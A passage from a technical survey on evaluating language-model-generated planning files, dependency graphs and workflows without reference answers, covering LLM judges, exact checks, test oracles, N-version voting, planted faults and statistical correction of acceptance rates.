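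But the check becomes less repeatable. The closure algorithm always gives the same answer for the same graph. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a paper on agents for spatial reasoning, the judge Gemma4-31B repeated its verdict only 91.3% of the time.

The model that judges a plan may also repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote it. If a model takes "biweekly" to mean twice a week when it writes a maintenance schedule, it will probably find nothing wrong with that schedule later. Using a different model as the judge only partly solves this problem. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Compilation* that different language models make correlated errors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

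Rosa and colleagues' critic isn't fully independent of the planner either. It receives the results from the planner and VAL, and it is prompted to accept by default when all automatic checks succeed, unless it can identify a concrete contradiction or omission. This default is a sensible defence against pedantic objections, but it also biases the critic towards accepting any solvable file as faithful, even one that isn't.

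### Two poor results on planning files

Rosa and colleagues compared the verdicts of their critic, GPT-4.1 mini, with their own reading of 24 files. They asked whether each file was faithful to the text, regardless of whether it matched the reference:

| Critic's verdict | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of 24 cases. Of the files it accepted, 75% were faithful, compared with 67% of those it rejected and 71% overall, so its verdict is of very little use in predicting whether a file is faithful. The sample is small, but a critic that was usually right would be unlikely to do this badly on it.

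In one wrong acceptance, the file omitted an objective stated in the text, which was to minimise the number of times a rover recharges. In one wrong rejection, the critic objected that a crate could not be both "clear" and on top of another crate, but in that domain "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

The appendix allows a rough check of a stronger critic, GPT-5.5, which apparently also wrote the files it judged. Of its 117 final files for the Planetarium puzzles, five were not equivalent to the reference, and the critic accepted all five. The one file it rejected was equivalent. A critic can also help by catching errors in early drafts, but in these runs repairs raised the number of equivalent files by only one.

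In an older test with a similar result, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025, *TEXT2WORLD*) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write action rules for planning domains. People and a language model then looked for errors independently. The language model's verdicts were 55% accurate, and it found 45% of the errors. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.10, compared with 0.08 from the counts in Rosa and colleagues' audit. Models have changed so much since early 2025 that this result is mainly of historical interest.

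### Skipped steps in plausible records

In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured what judges miss by planting known faults. They took ten operating procedures, for tasks such as patient intake and aircraft inspection, and checked a graph of each by hand. With 20 requests per procedure, they had 200 correct executions. They then made six copies of each execution, each with one fault, for 1,200 faulty cases.

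The best of four judges, GPT-5.4, received the instructions, the request, the final answer and a record of the steps taken. It accepted all 200 correct executions but missed 29.0% of the faulty ones. In a second test, Singh and colleagues also gave it the graph of the steps that the request required. It again missed 29.0%. The table shows how many of the 200 cases of each kind it missed:

| Planted fault | Missed with the record | Missed with record and graph |
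|---|---|---|
| Required step missing | 150 | 157 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 186 | 185 |
| Extra action | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong branch | 0 | 0 |
| General rule broken, such as privacy | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong output format | 5 | 1 |

Almost all the errors the judges missed are skipped steps and wrong orders. A reachability test is weak on the same two kinds of error, so a judge added to catch what the test misses may miss many of the same errors. The experiment did not test this directly, because the judges compared executions with a procedure, not graphs with a text.

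The judge seems not to have compared the required steps with the record one by one. Its problem was probably not a lack of information about those steps, since giving it the expected graph didn't help. Singh and colleagues instead had a language model list the steps in the record and an ordinary program match them against the expected graph. With GPT-4o listing the steps, this method detected all 1,200 faults and raised no false alarms. With GPT-5.4, it also detected every fault but flagged 25 of the 200 correct executions.

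This remedy needs a graph that people have already checked, and a team with a newly generated graph does not have one. Singh and colleagues also tested whether models could produce the graphs from the full procedures. GPT-5.4 recovered 55% of the steps and 31% of the dependencies.

### Where judges agree with people

Judges do much better on some other tasks. In *D3-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks from scientific data analysis, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on 48 of 52 outputs, for a kappa of 0.85. It wrongly rejected the other four and accepted no bad outputs. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), the researchers agreed with their judge on 41 of 50 checks of whether a step had achieved its purpose, and on 43 of 50 final evaluations.

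The closest parallel to planning comes from mathematics. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and their co-authors used language models to translate 227 textbook statements into the language of the proof assistant Lean. Lean can check whether a translation is well formed but, like a planner, can't check whether it has the intended meaning. The researchers accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

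On a random sample of 59 outputs from a separate system, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Pairs of reviewers agreed with each other on 76% to 91% of cases. Of the 46 outputs that the rule accepted, the reviewers considered 44 faithful. Its rejections were less reliable. Of the seven outputs that compiled but failed the judges, the reviewers considered three faithful.

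A pair of judges can therefore be a good filter for translations of a single mathematical statement. A planning file is harder to judge in one respect, because it contains dozens of facts and one missing fact can change the task.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly everything is correct. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), people approved 122 of 130 readouts of a coding model's goals. GPT-5 agreed with them 93.8% of the time but caught only one of the eight bad readouts, and a judge that approved everything would have had the same agreement. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18 for GPT-5, against 0.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught six of the eight. Similarly, so few of GPT-5.5's files for the Planetarium puzzles were wrong that a critic that approved all of them would have high agreement.

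### Judges that reject too much

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on formulas about what groups of agents can achieve over time. The judges compared each formula with a reference, and two experts labelled 598 of the same formulas. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for the open model Llama 3.3 70B, 0.24 for GPT-5.4 and 0.16 for GPT-5.2.

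Most of the mistakes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 made were about names. They rejected formulas that used `patient_discharged` where the reference had `discharged`, although they had been instructed to accept such changes. When both rejected a formula that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times. GPT-5.4 was just as strict with its own formulas, so favouritism wasn't the cause.

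Aruta and colleagues show that a team can't pick a judge by how well it performs the task itself. Their broader conclusion, that the best generators make the worst judges, seems too broad for six models and one recurring dispute about names. They also chose a sample with many disputed cases, which lowers every kappa.

False rejections matter more as the writers improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful outputs and correctly rejects 90% of unfaithful ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are unfaithful, the judge rejects 450 unfaithful outputs and 50 faithful ones. If only 50 are unfaithful, it rejects 45 unfaithful outputs and 95 faithful ones, so most of its rejections are mistaken even though its error rates are the same.

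This happened in the Lean experiments. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, accepted 21% of the statements in its own translations and 83% of those in translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A closer review of the 54 outputs it rejected from the newer models found only four translation errors. Counting every rejection as a translation error would have greatly overstated how often the newer models failed.

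That review is also the best evidence for current models as judges. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, examined each rejected output, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in a second stage. The researchers first tried the method on 69 rejections that people had labelled. Where two of the human reviewers agreed, the method matched their label at least as often as the third reviewer did. A weakness is that Opus 5.5 also reviewed its own translations. Some support doesn't depend on any model's opinion, because nine pairs of outputs with different grades were proved equivalent in Lean.

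### Exact checks first

A judge's time and errors are wasted on questions that a program can settle. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, make this case for graphs that represent the claims in a text and the reasons for and against them. They assign each property to the cheapest tool that can decide it:

| Property | Example | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | No cycles or duplicate identifiers | Ordinary program |
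| Semantic (in the formal sense) | The main claim survives the attacks on it | Solver |
| Contextual | The graph matches what the text argues | Language model, then a person if doubt remains |

For dependency graphs, the first row would include a topological sort and the second a planner, where steps can undo one another's results.

They tested the first row by planting 404 defects in 112 graphs that people had annotated. Gemini 3.7 Flash found between 96% and 100% of each type of defect, including 97% of the cycles. But it flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed across three identical requests. A typical verdict took 2.8 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for a program that is guaranteed to find every such defect. The graphs had at most ten nodes, so the language model might miss more defects in larger ones.

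The experiment did not test the other two rows, but there is a hint in favour of the language model on contextual questions. Bąba and Chudziak had filled in one field, the type of argument, mechanically. Most of the language model's objections concerned this field, and they were largely correct.

Neither tool covered invalid argument types, which appeared in 21% of the graphs that the same model generated. The program couldn't detect them because the format allowed any text in that field, and the language model had no list of permitted types to check against. Declaring such a list would let a program catch these errors.

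Exact evidence is more reliable than a language-model judge but usually applies to fewer cases. *ProofPatch* (2026) compares the two on translations into Lean. On 143 graduate-level statements, a language model flagged 78 as unfaithful, 40 of them correctly, while evidence from Lean flagged eight, seven of them correctly. When this evidence could overrule the language model, it changed only seven verdicts in the whole experiment, five of them for the better. No formal proof was available for most of the errors.

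### Judge scores beside exact matches

*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) reports two scores for the same workflows, the share whose conditions exactly match the correct workflow and the share that Claude Opus 4.6 judged valid. The workflows route customers in a Microsoft contact centre, for example by raising a caller's priority every ten seconds. A program generated 635 written rules and the correct workflow for each.

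They compared a single long prompt with two systems in which the model writes a compact description and a compiler turns it into the workflow. The full system also selects the relevant vocabulary first. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Method | Exact conditions | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | Single prompt | 56.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | Full system | 82.2 | 80.6 |
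| GPT-4.1 | Single prompt | 70.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full system | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Single prompt | 87.2 | 84.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | Compiler only | 83.0 | 88.8 |

Both scores rise sharply for GPT-5.3-chat, which makes the improvement more credible than either score alone. For Opus 4.6, the scores move in opposite directions because the compiler nests conditions differently from the reference without changing their logic. The exact comparison counts these correct workflows as wrong, while the judge accepts them.

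For GPT-4.1, the exact score rises by eight points while the judge's score falls slightly. Ordering errors may account for the difference, since the exact score covers only conditions, while the judge's score covers the whole workflow, including the order of actions. Wrong order appears in about half of the judge's explanations for failures. These explanations also show that a judge can detect ordering errors, which GPT-5.4 did not do in the *ContractEval* experiment. It probably helped that Iyer and colleagues gave their judge a detailed rulebook and that the workflows state their order explicitly.

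Two of the researchers labelled 100 workflows without knowing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 91, for a kappa of 0.82. Half of the sample had passed and half had failed, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored only about 50%. This is strong evidence that the judge is reliable, though both researchers had helped build the system.

They advise giving the generator and the judge the same rulebook. For example, if a rule covers all customers except those in Italy or France, the correct condition is "not in Italy and not in France", but a judge that checks for the word "or" will reject it.

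### Verifiers trained on damaged graphs

*GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph neural network, rather than a general language model, to judge plans that call software tools. Each plan is a graph whose nodes are tool calls, each with a description of the step, and whose edges are dependencies. The network receives the user's request, the step descriptions, the types of data that each tool takes and produces, and counts of how often one tool follows another.

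In each of three rounds, every node combines its own features with information from the steps before and after it. The network then scores the whole plan between 0 and 1 and estimates the risk that each node is the wrong tool and that each edge is missing a step. If the plan's score is too low, a language model may replace or insert tools at the high-risk nodes and edges, and the system keeps the new plan only if it scores higher.

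Hao and colleagues make the training labels by damaging correct plans. They replace a tool with a similar one, delete intermediate steps, or merge several steps into one. The damaged plan must still connect tools with compatible data types, so the network can't rely only on spotting broken connections. The target score is exp(−c/τ), where c is the total penalty for the damage and τ controls how quickly the score falls, so an undamaged plan has a target of 1.

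The table shows the share of plans that exactly matched the reference, in per cent, when GPT-4o wrote each plan in one go and could then revise it once:

| Feedback for the revision | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| None, the model revises on its own | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Language model as verifier | 34.0 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 26.5 |
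| Rule check of data types | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| GNNVerifier | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

Feedback from a language model made plans much worse on DailyLife, a set of everyday tasks. The revised plans still used almost all the right tools but connected them wrongly. GNNVerifier improved the plans on all four datasets, although a simple rule check did nearly as well on UltraTool. When Hao and colleagues removed the exchange of information between neighbouring steps, the gains almost disappeared on Multimedia and became a small loss on HuggingFace. The graph's structure therefore seems to matter more than the extra features.

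These figures measure the plans after revision, not how often the network judges a plan correctly. The researchers trained the network on faults they had designed, so it may miss other kinds of mistakes. Most importantly, it needed about 3,000 reference plans for each dataset. A company with a large archive of checked plans for the same tools could train such a verifier, but a team that has just converted its first procedure into a graph could not.

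## How can correctness be estimated without a reference answer?

Software testers have dealt with this question for decades. They call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) collected 694 publications on it. Some programs are hard to test because people wrote them "to determine the answer in the first place". Generated graphs are hard to check for the same reason, since a company that already had a correct graph of its procedure wouldn't need a language model to draw one.

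Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. SOPStruct's reachability test is not sound, because it accepts the casserole graph without the egg, and it is not complete, because it rejects a faithful graph of the circular office rules.

An oracle can be useful even if it is neither sound nor complete. A partial oracle answers only some questions, such as whether a tool exists or whether a particular plan works. People without a reference graph usually know many such facts, and a graph that contradicts any of them is wrong.

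### Tool lists and inventories

When software carries out the steps of a plan, the software determines which steps are possible. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to check AI agents that call tools. Its scoring program replays an agent's calls in order. A call passes if the tool exists, its arguments have the right form, the values it refers to are available, its preconditions hold and the test environment accepts it. The scoring uses no language model, and any sequence of calls that runs gets full marks, whether or not it resembles a recorded solution.

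A separate component checks plans before the agent acts. It is a language model with a list of five checks, which the table applies to the payment procedure from earlier:

| Check | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Tool and schema | "Pay" calls a tool that the company doesn't have. |
| Dependencies | "Pay" uses an entry number that no earlier step returns. |
| Information | "Pay" needs bank details that nobody has asked for yet. |
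| Preconditions | The payment tool requires an authorisation that no step obtains. |
| State | The plan pays an invoice that an earlier step has cancelled. |

The fourth check can find a missing approval even if the language model never wrote the requirement down, because the requirement comes from the payment tool. The planner can't find it in that case. If the approval rule exists only in the written procedure and the tool pays without approval, the fourth check also misses the problem.

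A list of what is actually available at the start is just as useful for checking a dependency graph. If GPT-4 has listed "approval" among the ordinary inputs of "pay", a list containing only the invoice and the bank details reveals the mistake, because approval is not on it.

Rezaeian and colleagues also show how much a final result can hide. For a run with T calls, they define the first-error depth as the position of the first call that can't run, or T + 1 if all of them can. Let q be the share of runs without an invalid call, s the success rate of those runs, and r the success rate of the others. The overall success rate is then

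success = q·s + (1 − q)·r

In one test, Llama 4 Maverick followed unchecked plans in 200 runs. Only 10 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, for an overall success rate of 74%. An invalid call, such as trying to delete a contact by phone number instead of the stored identifier, is harmless if the tool rejects it and the agent tries again. It matters more if each attempt costs money or someone is waiting.

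In this test, checking plans beforehand raised the share of runs without invalid calls from 5% to 88% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 47% to 94% for GPT-5.4. It had no consistent benefit on a third benchmark, which involves airline and retail customers. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans made in advance go out of date there as the customer replies.

They also point out that an executable run can still be wrong. An agent that looks up the wrong contact and deletes it passes every check in the table.

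### Plans and states with known results

A team without a reference model may still know one plan that works and another that doesn't. In the briefcase story, the three-step plan works, but it fails without the step of taking out the paycheck. VAL can replay both versions in a generated model, where the full plan should succeed and the shortened one should fail.

A known-bad plan is often more informative than a known-good one. A working plan still works after a precondition is removed, so a known-good plan can reveal a missing effect or an invented requirement, but not a missing precondition. If the language model omits the fact that the paycheck starts in the briefcase, the known-bad plan becomes valid in the generated model, which exposes the error. A bad plan should differ from a good one in only one respect, because a plan with several mistakes may fail for a reason other than the one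 being tested.

Known states can serve the same purpose. In an approach called Thought of Search, a language model writes two Python functions instead of PDDL files. One lists the states that can follow a given state, and the other recognises goal states. An ordinary search program then uses both to find a solution. Originally a human expert had to read the code and point out mistakes. Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), replace the expert with tests and send any failure back to the model. The table shows their tests for the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24:

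| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Known goals and non-goals | [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] is not. |
| Known next states | [6, 4] can lead to [24], [2] or [−2]. |
| Partial soundness test | Every move leaves exactly one number fewer. |
| Generic tests | The function finishes within a second and doesn't alter the state it receives. |

GPT-4o's first attempts at this game solved 70% of the instances on average. The average rose to 90% once the code passed the soundness tests and to 100% once it also produced all the known next states. This took an average of 3.4 calls to the model, including the first two.

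The partial soundness test needs no solved examples, only a fact that is true of every legal move. It helped in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing stones around a warehouse. Without the test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that checked for walls but not for other stones, so two stones could share a square. The code passed all its unit tests but solved none of the puzzles. A rule that the player and the stones must all be in different places would have caught the error in the first faulty state. With that rule added, the code that passed every test solved 82% of the puzzles.

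Cao and colleagues warn that passing every test does not guarantee soundness or completeness, because the tests may not cover the faulty case. But a rule such as "every item is in exactly one place" is easy to write for the briefcase task too, and it applies to every state a planner visits.

### Running plans in a simulator

A simulator can check cases that nobody anticipated. *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write both PDDL files, then compares them with an environment whose rules the model can't read. The environment reports only whether an action is possible and whether a plan has reached the goal.

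Searching for a plan alone gives the language model little feedback, because a small mistake in the action definitions can prevent the planner from finding any plan. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore use random sequences of actions, called exploration walks. They generate sequences that are possible under one set of rules, measure how often these are possible under the other, and then repeat the test in reverse.

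Suppose the generated "move" action lacks the precondition that the briefcase is at the starting location. Some walks under the generated rules will then move the briefcase from a place where it isn't, and these will fail in the environment. If the generated action instead requires the briefcase to be empty, walks from the environment will fail under the generated rules. The score also rises gradually as the rules improve, so it can show which of two broken models is closer to correct.

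With these scores as feedback, GPT-4 produced files that led to valid plans for 66% of the tasks in ten domains. A single attempt without feedback reached 34%, and GPT-4 solved 29% when it wrote the plans itself. These results are from 2024, but the method isn't specific to GPT-4.

Walks don't test the goal, so the environment also has to report whether a plan has succeeded. They are also likely to miss a rule that matters only in a rare situation. The environments in these experiments were themselves simulated from reference PDDL files. A company would have to build a similar simulation for its payment procedure, since it can't try out random bank transfers.

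In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025), language models explore an unfamiliar environment and update their PDDL files as they go. In 100 attempts with DeepSeek-R1, the solver reported 177 errors, and another 66 appeared only in simulation.

### Changing the input and predicting the result

We can sometimes say how an answer should change when the input changes, even if we don't know the answer itself. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and we can check this without knowing the value of e⁰·³. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

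The table lists some relations for procedures and their graphs:

| Change | Expected result | Possible cause if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rename everything in a graph consistently | The verdict stays the same. | The checker has a bug. |
| Delete "place" from the casserole graph and leave the rest alone | The graph fails. | The checker ignores missing inputs. |
| Delete "bake" from the graph | The graph fails. | The goal comes from the graph itself. |
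| Delete the egg from the recipe and generate a new graph | The new graph has no egg. | The model writes recipes from memory. |
| Swap two sentences about independent steps | The new graph has the same dependencies. | The model takes the order of the text for a requirement. |

Renaming objects would have exposed the bug that makes VAL treat `(P OA OB)` and `(P O AOB)` as the same fact. If we rename OA to X throughout, the two facts no longer form the same string, and VAL's verdict on the invalid plan changes.

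SOPStruct's encoding passes the second test but not the third. If "place" is missing, no step produces the filled dish, so "dot" can't run. If "bake" is missing, the remaining three steps can still run, and the goal no longer includes the casserole because no step produces it, so the graph passes even though its plan ends with an unbaked dish. Taking the goal from the recipe instead of the graph would fix this.

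The last two tests involve the source text, so they can detect errors that any check of a single graph would miss. If the model returns the same graph for the recipes with and without the egg, we can tell without drawing either graph by hand that at least one is wrong.

Language models complicate these tests because they may give different answers to the same request. Barr and colleagues describe statistical versions for programs with random output. For example, a tester can generate ten graphs from each version of the text and check whether graphs from different versions differ more than graphs from the same version. New names should be ordinary words, because replacing "egg" with a random string removes knowledge that the model may legitimately use to understand the recipe.

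These checks can all miss a mistake the model makes consistently. A model that leaves out every approval will still do so when the steps are renamed or the sentences are reordered.

### Agreement between several versions

Another old idea is N-version programming, in which several people independently write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and the majority output is used. The main obstacle used to be cost, since three programs cost about three times as much as one. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started to experiment with the method again.

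For a procedure, a team could generate three graphs from the same text and compare them on specific questions, such as whether the payment depends on the approval. Comparing whole graphs doesn't work as well because correct graphs can differ.

Agreement between versions is weaker evidence of correctness when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each graph answers such a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases, and the majority is wrong in 2.8%. Now suppose each graph is still wrong 10% of the time, but in 5% of cases the text misleads all three, and their other errors are independent. All three are then wrong in about 5% of cases, 50 times as often as before, and the majority is wrong in 5.8%. Adding more versions can't bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

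*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programmers' errors are independent. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. According to the summary in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), each version was extremely reliable on its own, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

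The finding drew criticism from supporters of the method. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stress that they tested only whether failures are statistically independent. Their result doesn't show that voting is useless. In the example above, voting still reduces the error rate from 10% to 5.8%, but it would be a mistake to use the 2.8% figure, which assumes independent failures.

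There is even less reason to assume that errors are independent with language models than with programmers. Three graphs from one model are all shaped by the same training, and graphs from different models are still based on the same text, which may be ambiguous. Disagreement between graphs is therefore more useful than agreement. If two graphs make the payment depend on an approval and the third doesn't, at least one graph is wrong or the text is unclear, and a person can check the relevant sentence in the text.

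### Choosing from a pool of candidates

*Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) also generates many versions but looks for the best one instead of a majority. Several copies of a language model each describe every action in a domain. Any description of one action can be combined with any description of another, so N copies and M actions produce up to Nᴹ complete sets. A planner then checks which sets are solvable.

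Before the planner runs, a filter removes PDDL action descriptions that don't fit the prose. A sentence encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, encodes both the prose description of an action and its PDDL version. If the two lists aren't similar enough, the filter discards the PDDL version. Huang and colleagues set the threshold from examples with known answers, so that the filter should keep a correct PDDL version 80% of the time.

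With ten copies of the model, the filter reduced 31,483 combinations to 1,051 (3.3%), and the share of solvable sets rose from 10.9% to 23.0%. This saves the planner much work, but it isn't direct evidence of faithfulness because the researchers didn't measure how many of the remaining sets were correct. They list the lack of a suitable measure as a limitation.

A large pool also makes solvability weaker evidence. Even before filtering, 3,419 of the sets were solvable, and they can't all describe the same task correctly. The number rose to 8,039 when business students without planning experience described the domains more vaguely. Some of these sets are reasonable alternatives, such as those for a book-shelving domain that allow only books of the same category to be stacked together. A planner can't determine which version the user meant, but the user can if shown the difference.

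Four experts compared the pipeline's plans with plans from a reference model and plans that a language model had written directly. On average, they ranked the reference plans first and the pipeline's second. In a dungeon game, however, they preferred the language model's plans even to the reference plans, because those plans included picking up a sword. The task didn't require a sword, but experienced players would take one. Human judgement is the best available standard for what a text means, but people may also reward things the text doesn't require.

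### Planting faults to test the checker

All of these checks make mistakes, so a team needs to know how often. It can plant faults in correct structures, as Singh and colleagues did to test their judges, then see which faults the checker misses and how often it wrongly flags the undamaged originals. The altered casserole graphs were a small test of this kind.

Huang and colleagues use four kinds of damage to train their sentence encoder, and the same four work well for testing a checker. The last column assumes that the planner needs the action to reach the goal:

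| Damage to an action | Example for "move briefcase" | Does the planner notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a fact | It no longer matters where the briefcase is. | Never for a precondition, often for an effect |
| Negate a fact | The briefcase must not be at the point of departure. | Sometimes |
| Swap a fact between preconditions and effects | The briefcase must already be at the destination. | Often |
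| Add a contradictory fact | The briefcase must be in two places at once. | Yes, if the precondition can never be true |

A checker's score therefore depends heavily on the mix of faults in the test set. A reachability test would score very well if most of the faults were contradictory preconditions, but very badly if most were missing preconditions. The mix should resemble the mistakes that language models make, and the experiments with generated domains suggest that missing preconditions are common.

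Planting faults also requires correct examples paired with text. Where no human-written pairs exist, a team can start from the formal file and have a language model write the text. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this with GPT-5 and required it to use the exact names of actions and object types from the PDDL file. This keeps the text accurate but makes it easier to check than an ordinary procedure, where the same form may have three names. A checker may therefore do worse on real documents than such a test suggests.

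### Correcting an acceptance rate

Once we know a checker's error rates, we can correct the share of outputs it accepts. Let sensitivity be the share of faithful outputs that the checker accepts, and specificity the share of unfaithful outputs that it rejects. If p is the true share of faithful outputs, the checker accepts

acceptance rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the faithful outputs it rightly accepts, and the second the unfaithful ones it lets through. Solving for p gives

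p = (acceptance rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct graphs and rejects 60% of graphs with planted faults. If it accepts 80% of a new batch, the estimated share of correct graphs is p = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. But real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. If the judge rejects only 40% of graphs with real faults, the true share is about 57%. An audit, in which people check a sample of real outputs, avoids this problem.

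The critic of Rosa and colleagues shows what happens when a checker is weak. In their audit of 24 files, it accepted 9 of the 17 faithful files and rejected 4 of the 7 unfaithful ones. Its sensitivity was therefore 9/17, or 53%, and its specificity 4/7, or 57%. The denominator is only about 0.10, so every percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the result by about ten points:

| Acceptance rate | Implied share of faithful files |
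|---|---|
| 40% | −28% |
| 45% | 21% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 55% | 120% |

With these error rates, the formula gives a possible result only for acceptance rates between 43% and 53%. The 71% in the table just repeats the share of faithful files in the audit (17 of 24), because the critic accepted exactly half of the audited files.

A single file can invalidate the calculation. If the critic had accepted one more unfaithful file, its specificity would be 3/7 and the denominator would be negative, meaning the critic would do slightly worse than chance.

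This example illustrates the formula but is weak evidence of the true quality of Rosa and colleagues' files. Their sample was small, and they chose it to cover different categories rather than at random. The even split of 12 accepted and 12 rejected files suggests that the critic's verdict was one of the categories. If so, the sample doesn't give the critic's usual sensitivity and specificity.

When files are sampled by verdict, it is better to estimate overall faithfulness by weighting the faithful share of each group by that group's share of the batch. In the audited sample, 75% of accepted files and 67% of rejected files were faithful. If the critic accepts 55% of the whole batch, the estimate is 0.55 × 75% + 0.45 × 67%, or 71%. The estimate always falls between 0% and 100% because it is a weighted average of two observed shares. The method requires the audited files to be chosen at random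 within each group from that same batch.

### How wide is the interval?

A corrected estimate should come with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the audit. Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 graphs. In an audit, it accepted 90 of 100 faithful graphs and rejected 40 of 50 unfaithful ones. The correction formula then estimates that 71% of the 1,000 graphs are faithful. The 95% interval is about 4 points either way if we treat the judge's error rates as exact, but about 8.5 points if we include the uncertainty in those rates. Having the judge grade a million more graphs would narrow this only to about 7.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 150 graphs that people checked.

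Prediction-powered inference is a newer method that combines many automatic verdicts with a few human ones. It doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It starts from the judge's acceptance rate on a large batch and corrects it by the judge's average error on a random sample that people have also checked:

estimate = acceptance rate in the batch + (faithful share in the sample − acceptance rate in the sample)

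Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 1,000 graphs. People check a random sample of 100 further graphs from the same source. The judge accepts 82 of these, but people find 70 faithful, so the estimated share of faithful graphs is 80% + (70% − 82%), or 68%.

The benefit depends on how often the judge is wrong about individual graphs. If it wrongly accepts 15 of the 100 and wrongly rejects 3, the interval is about ±8.4 points. The human verdicts alone would give ±9 points, so the judge spares people from reading about 16 more graphs. A judge that wrongly accepts only 3 and wrongly rejects 1 would narrow the interval to about ±4.6 points, as narrow as if people had checked almost 380 graphs.

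Rosa and colleagues' critic was wrong about 11 of 24 files, which is too often for it to help. If the 24 files had been a random sample, the human verdicts alone would give a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Adding the critic's verdicts on a large batch would widen it to about 26 points. Refined versions of the method prevent this by reducing the judge's weight as its agreement with the human verdicts falls, so a judge close to guessing barely affects the result.
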